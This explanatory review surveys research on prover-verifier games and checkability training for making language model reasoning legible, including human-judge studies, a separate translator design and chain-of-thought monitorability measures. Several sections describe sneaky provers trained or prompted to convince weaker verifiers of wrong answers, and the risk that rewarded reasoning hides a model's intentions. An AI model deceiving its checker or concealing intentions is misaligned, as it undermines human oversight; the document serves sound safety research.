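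The verifier became almost perfect when it could question one prover. The other protocols brought no improvement. Hammond and Adam-Day attribute this mainly to the task, which a verifier that can ask questions can solve simply by picking a random point in one graph and asking the prover for its counterpart in the other. The verifier in the 2021 game cannot send anything, so it cannot use this method. The result illustrates what questions can add, but it is weak evidence of how the protocols would compare on other tasks.

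The second task was closer to real use. It used 4,877 programming problems, each with a correct Python solution and one that contained a subtle bug, typically a change of about seven characters. GPT-4o served as the prover and the smaller GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. Over eight rounds, Hammond and Adam-Day trained both models on the conversations in which the models had earned a reward. Every protocol did modestly better than a verifier trained to judge the code without a prover. The researchers' own two protocols gained the most, about 11%.

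Some of that gain probably came from a weak baseline. The lone verifier initially rejected too much code, and training it only on its correct verdicts made this worse. When the researchers replaced some of its verdicts with the true labels, its accuracy rose considerably, but the same change helped some of the protocols and hurt others. Exchanging messages with a prover also helped the verifier before either was trained, so the 11% does not measure the effect of the game alone.

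Hammond and Adam-Day also ran each test case ten times and counted the cases the verifier got wrong every time. Most protocols had clearly fewer of these than a verifier working alone, and the version with two separately questioned provers had the fewest. This is a useful check for consistent blind spots, but it is milder than a frozen-verifier test because it uses the provers from training instead of new ones trained to exploit the finished verifier.

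### Other trained games

Kim and Lee found part of OpenAI's pattern in much smaller, openly available models. In their variant, a "translator" rewrites another model's solution in a form that the verifier can check, playing either a faithful or a sneaky role. They gave the sneaky translator the correct answer so that it could avoid that answer without solving the problem. The sneaky translator needed more steps to find convincing wrong solutions in the second round than in the first. But one model again played both roles, and Kim and Lee reported only two rounds, so this is weaker evidence of robustness than OpenAI's separate attacks. The translator had 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and the verifier had 1.5 billion. In a preliminary trial with a verifier a third that size, the solutions showed little visible improvement.

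*Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game* (2025) uses the prover and verifier roles for a different purpose. A model solves a problem and then receives comments from a critic that may be helpful or misleading. Training rewards the model for correcting a wrong solution after good advice and for keeping a right one after bad advice. The paper calls this model the prover, but its role is closer to a verifier's, since it must decide whether to believe the critic.

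*Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) treats a system that searches for evidence and then answers questions as a loose version of the game. Its sneaky searcher tries to find evidence that is sufficient but so difficult that the answering model wrongly declines to use it. This tests whether the model accepts good evidence (completeness), while OpenAI's sneaky prover tests whether the verifier rejects wrong answers (soundness).

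### Deceptive provers without training

A more recent test used newer models but did not train them. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 the correct answers to 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions and told it to defend a wrong option for each. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as verifier and was not told about this instruction.

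The researchers used a protocol from *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026). The prover breaks its argument into three to five claims that can be checked separately. The verifier then accepts the answer, rejects it or challenges the weakest claim, for up to twelve rounds. Haiku, the verifier, accepted 12 of the 198 wrong answers (6.1%). When the researchers also told Sonnet, the prover, that the verifier was a smaller model and that Sonnet should keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 18 (9.1%). The difference could easily be due to chance.

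These rates look low, but Haiku was also strict with correct answers. In a separate run on the same questions, with Sonnet trying to answer correctly, Haiku accepted only 101 of Sonnet's 151 correct first answers without a change. It also accepted 7 of the 47 wrong ones, or 15%, a higher rate than for the deliberate lies. The numbers are small, but a plausible reason for the difference is that honest mistakes tend to fall on hard questions, where the verifier is likely to struggle too, while the lies were spread over easy questions as well.

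The stress test covers only two ways of lying, both prompted by a written instruction. Neither model was trained against the other, whereas OpenAI's sneaky provers had thousands of training steps to find a weakness. The test therefore does not show whether the prover-verifier game makes a verifier more robust, or how Haiku would fare against a prover trained to fool it. No people took part, so the rates do not estimate how often a human would be deceived.

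On harder questions, Haiku's approval was no longer a reason to trust an answer. It accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong first answers and only 25% of its correct ones on 513 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge across many fields. When Gemini 3.1 Pro verified answers from GPT-5.5, a stronger pair, it accepted 73% of the correct answers and 37% of the wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Haiku may have lacked the knowledge or tools to check the difficult claims, and so challenged only those it partly understood.

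## Tests with human judges and the cost in accuracy

The small verifier stands in for people, so the 2024 method is useful only if solutions that a small model can check are also easier for people to check. Kirchner and colleagues first trained the prover on school mathematics without a verifier, rewarding it only for correct final answers. Accuracy rose, but the solutions grew longer because the prover began to solve each question in several ways. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible, though the answers were still correct. After about 8,000 steps, accuracy dropped sharply because the solutions had reached the maximum length.

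People with little time to check these solutions became slower and less accurate at judging them as training went on, though they could reliably tell right from wrong in the starting model's solutions. OpenAI reported that the judges made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimised solutions. The decline was greatest on questions that the prover often got wrong, where checking matters most.

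### The main study

The researchers paid 75 judges to decide whether solutions to problems from the GSM test set were correct, giving them 45 seconds per solution. The solutions came from the starting model, from two stages of the correctness-only training, and from the helpful prover at the end of each round of checkability training. For each problem and each model, the researchers used at most one correct and one incorrect solution. In each round, about a third of the problems yielded only one kind even after 128 attempts, and the researchers dropped these.

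Every judge saw a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions from each model, so guessing would give a score of about 50%. No judge worked for more than four hours, which limited practice and fatigue. The team excluded four judges whose results were statistically no better than chance. In all, the team collected 15,983 judgements.

The judges could not use scratch paper or a calculator, and had to guess if they ran out of time. They never learned whether they had been right. Their instructions were to overlook clumsy language and concentrate on the mathematics. In one sample task, a container holds five animals, and the solution includes the words "the pink frog is a green toad". The judge had to ignore this and check that the animals and the container together weigh 260 pounds, which is correct.

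Over the rounds of checkability training, the judges became more accurate on the helpful prover's solutions and needed less time to label them correctly. By the end, these solutions were only as legible as the starting model's, so the early rounds must have reduced legibility before later rounds restored it. The prover also became much better at solving the problems, with no net loss of legibility, whereas training only for correctness had made solutions less legible.

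Summaries of the study tend to omit this distinction. Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite the study as showing that the training makes solutions easier for raters with limited time to check. The solutions were easier to check than those from a model trained only for correctness, but not easier than those from the model before training.

There are many judgements, but they cover a single training run with one size of verifier. Dropping the one-sided problems may also have affected the comparison. A more accurate model gets more problems right every time, so the problems left for its judges are probably harder. This could make the correctness-only model look somewhat less legible than it was. It would also mean that the helpful prover stayed as legible on harder questions.

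### The evidence that sneaky solutions fool people

Kirchner and colleagues also wrote in their abstract that people became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions as training went on. If so, mistakes that fool a small verifier would also tend to fool people, which would be a good reason to use the verifier as a stand-in for them. But this claim is based on an earlier pilot with only ten judges, who had a minute for each solution.

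Judges in the pilot saw the rounds in order over about a month, finishing round 0 before starting round 1. Kirchner and colleagues call the results potentially flawed because the judges may have learned or grown tired along the way. Practice would make later solutions look easier to judge, so the true decline in the judges' accuracy might be larger than the measured one. Fatigue, however, could produce a decline even if the solutions had not changed. Even at the end, the judges labelled a fairly high share of the sneaky solutions correctly.

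GPT-4's ratings give the claim some independent support, since they showed that the sneaky solutions were becoming sound except for one local flaw. Such solutions are plausibly harder for people to judge too, but the main study did not test this because it used only solutions from the helpful prover and the comparison models.

The same pilot included solutions from a prover trained only to get a high score from the verifier, with no helpful or sneaky role. The verifiers in that experiment became more robust in some respects, but the judges' accuracy did not change significantly over the rounds. If the result holds, making a verifier harder to fool is not enough to make solutions easier for people to read.

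### What a 45-second test can measure

Most adults can check a school mathematics problem if they have long enough, so the researchers used a time limit to make the judges weaker than the model. In 45 seconds, a judge can follow a clear solution but has no time to work through a confused one or solve the problem from scratch. The test is therefore a reasonable measure of how much effort it takes to follow a solution.

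A timed test with human judges cannot separate a solution that is hard to understand from one that is merely long. A judge who runs out of time halfway through a sound but wordy solution has to guess, and the study counts the result against the solution's legibility. This scoring is right for a company that needs to check thousands of short answers cheaply, but length matters much less to a mathematician who will spend a week on a proof.

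Expert review is also difficult for reasons that do not arise in school mathematics. A reviewer may not know whether a cited result is true, or may miss an assumption that fails in a rare case. More time or clearer prose does not always help with these problems. But experts can also run tests, look things up and ask the author questions, which the study did not allow. Its results could therefore be too optimistic or too pessimistic about expert review. Kirchner and colleagues describe time-limited accuracy as only one of many possible measures of legibility, and they called for more extensive studies with people.

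### The legibility tax

Checkability training raised accuracy about half as much as correctness-only training did. Kim and Lee read the final accuracies as roughly 60% and 80%, respectively, which would put the starting model at about 40%. The difference in accuracy between the two trained models is called the legibility tax.

Whether the loss in accuracy is worth accepting depends on how much clearer solutions help the judge. Suppose a person checks 100 answers from each of three models and uses only those that seem right. The models' accuracies in the table come from Kim and Lee's reading. The judge's error rates, 30% for illegible solutions and 15% for legible ones, are invented.

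| Model | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% accurate, illegible | 56 | 6 | 90% |
| 60% accurate, legible | 51 | 6 | 89% |
| 80% accurate, legible | 68 | 3 | 96% |

With these numbers, the loss in accuracy cancels the benefit. The judge catches a larger share of the second model's mistakes, but there are twice as many to catch. This calculation assumes the mistakes are honest. If a model is trying to deceive its user, its average accuracy on a test offers little protection, and the judge's ability to spot a wrong answer matters much more.

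The measured loss of accuracy may also overstate how much accuracy and legibility conflict. Kirchner and colleagues pointed out that they could have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when the model was less accurate but easier to follow, but they knew of no principled way to choose when to stop. Without a comparison to such a model, it is unclear how much better checkability training is than training less for correctness.

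Another reason is that the prover's text had to serve two purposes. A language model works through a problem by writing intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, and checkability training required those steps to be a clear explanation as well. People usually keep the two apart, working on scrap paper and then writing out a clean proof. Kirchner and colleagues suggested doing the same with models by training one only to be accurate and a second to turn the first model's working into a solution that people can check.

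Safety was another reason for proposing to train a separate translator. Rewarding a model's chain of thought for how it looks to a verifier might teach the model to write reassuring reasoning that hides its intentions. Training a separate translator would leave the original reasoning alone.

### A separate translator

Kim and Lee built this system. They train the solver only to get the right answer, then freeze it and train the translator to rewrite its working.

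This required a different definition of success. Under OpenAI's definition of completeness, the prover had to get every problem right and convince the verifier. Kim and Lee regard that as unnatural, because a model can be wrong about some problems and still give checkable solutions to the others. In their version, the verifier must accept the translator's solution whenever its answer is correct and reject every solution with a wrong answer. The translator must be faithful, meaning only that its final answer matches the solver's. They prove that an equilibrium in which the verifier commits first is equivalent to having a faithful translator and a verifier that meets both conditions.

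When the solver's answer is wrong, a faithful translator still has to defend it. Under the reward in the theorem, the translator earns more if the verifier accepts the wrong answer, so it does the same job as the sneaky translator. In practice, Kim and Lee reversed the sign of the reward in these cases, so a faithful translation with an above-average score loses points.

The change is weaker than it appears. Kim and Lee rescale the verifier's scores within each group of four translations to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which means no score can exceed about 1.7. A convincing translation of a wrong answer therefore loses at most 1.7 points, while any translation with a below-average score always loses 2. The translator is still penalized less for being slightly convincing than for being unconvincing.

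On 1,024 test problems, the base model answered 9.6% correctly and the trained solver answered 57.0% correctly. Adding the translator lowered the solver's score to 56.9%, a difference of about one problem. Kim and Lee's own version of the OpenAI method scored 22.3%.

Keeping the accuracy is relatively easy for the translator, because its prompt gives it the solver's final answer and tells it to end with that answer. It did so 99.8% of the time. Kim and Lee did not test with people whether the translations were easier to check, which is the harder question, but they observed that the solutions generally became shorter and more structured.

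One of their examples shows why a test with human judges is needed. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question asks for the total. Before training, the faithful translator was wordy but showed every step, including 42 + 126 = 168. After eight rounds, it gave the 42 and the 126 and then answered 168 without showing the addition. The trained sneaky translator gave the same two numbers but answered 126. Neither solution shows the addition, so a reader has to go back to the question to tell which answer is right. This is only one example, on an easy problem, but the faithful translator's shorter solution is not obviously easier to check than its original one.

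The comparison with the OpenAI method is also uneven. Kim and Lee's solver could write out its working before the translator began, while the prover in their baseline had to produce its finished proof at once. They acknowledge that this may be another main cause of the baseline's low accuracy. They also used a different training algorithm and verifier loss from OpenAI's, and stopped the baseline after four rounds because the sneaky prover could no longer catch up. In their experiments, the OpenAI method achieved about a quarter of the solver's gain in accuracy, compared with half in OpenAI's own. The prover was Llama 2, a small model from 2023, so it is still unknown how much accuracy a current model would lose.

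### How legible are newer reasoning models?

Since 2024, developers have trained many models to write long chains of thought before answering, mostly by rewarding correct final answers. This resembles the correctness-only training that made OpenAI's solutions unreadable. Researchers have measured the legibility of these models' output in several ways and have found conflicting results.

The most reassuring results come from a Google DeepMind paper, *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025). Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade the reasoning of five models, including its own, on difficult problems. Because a grader may favour its own reasoning, they repeated the test with Gemini 2.5 Flash, another of the five, and got similar results. Average legibility ranged from 97% for Qwen3 to 99.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. But the grader judged whether a person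 could follow the text, not whether a person could find a mistake in it, so confused reasoning could get full marks if it was easy to follow. The test also covered only reasoning that had led to a correct answer, and the grading instructions did not penalise length.

In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) asked 100 participants to rate explanations of answers to questions about the timing of events. Each participant saw one of four kinds of explanation, and DeepSeek-R1's original reasoning was rated worst. On a five-point scale, participants rated their understanding of it at 3.46, against 4.55 for short summaries of the same reasoning by another model. They rated the mental effort at 4.65 for the original reasoning and 2.87 for the summaries. By contrast, the AI grader in the DeepMind study had given DeepSeek-R1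 99.2% for legibility, though on different tasks.

These ratings support the idea of a separate translator, since a rewritten version was much easier to follow, but they do not show that it was easier to check. A summary of under 100 words has to leave things out, and readers may feel that they understand an argument even if the summary omits its faulty step.

A third approach is to test whether the reasoning helps a weaker model. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected about 84,000 chains of thought from 12 openly available models. They gave small models opening sections of each chain, in varying lengths, and recorded how often the small models then reached the right answer. Reasoning from more accurate models tended to be slightly less helpful, with a correlation of −0.39. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of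 the 12 but ranked eleventh for helpfulness.

This pattern looks like a legibility tax, but it has large exceptions. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 were among the four most accurate models and ranked first and third for helpfulness. Their reasoning was long and repetitive, which may be why people dislike reading it and small models benefit from it. The 12 models also differ in many ways besides accuracy, so the correlation does not show that training for accuracy caused the difference in helpfulness.

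Roytburg and colleagues then asked small models to judge whether a chain of thought was right or wrong, which is closer to the verifier's task. In mathematics, reasoning that was more helpful was also much easier to judge. In graduate-level science, this link disappeared after they controlled for length. They attribute the difference to the fact that a small model can redo a calculation from the text but cannot work out a scientific fact it does not know. The same limit would apply to a person reviewing work outside their field, however clearly the model had written it.

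They also found that, among correct answers, the scores from three reward models, which score answers during training, were almost unrelated to this kind of legibility. Training on such scores gives a model little incentive to write answers that are easier to check unless developers add one.

Roytburg and colleagues used no human readers, and they left out the leading commercial models because those show only summaries of their reasoning. Kirchner and colleagues proposed a roughly similar arrangement, in which the model keeps its working private and gives the user a separate text. However, they proposed training that text to be checkable, and a short summary is not necessarily checkable.

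Nobody appears to have published a replication of OpenAI's study with human judges, on newer models or harder problems. No laboratory appears to have said that it used checkability training in a released model, but laboratories do not disclose everything about their training, so some may have used the method without announcing it. When the work came out, Jan Hendrik Kirchner told VentureBeat (2024) that it was "fresh research that we just wrapped up", and co-author Yining Chen said it could help align future models.
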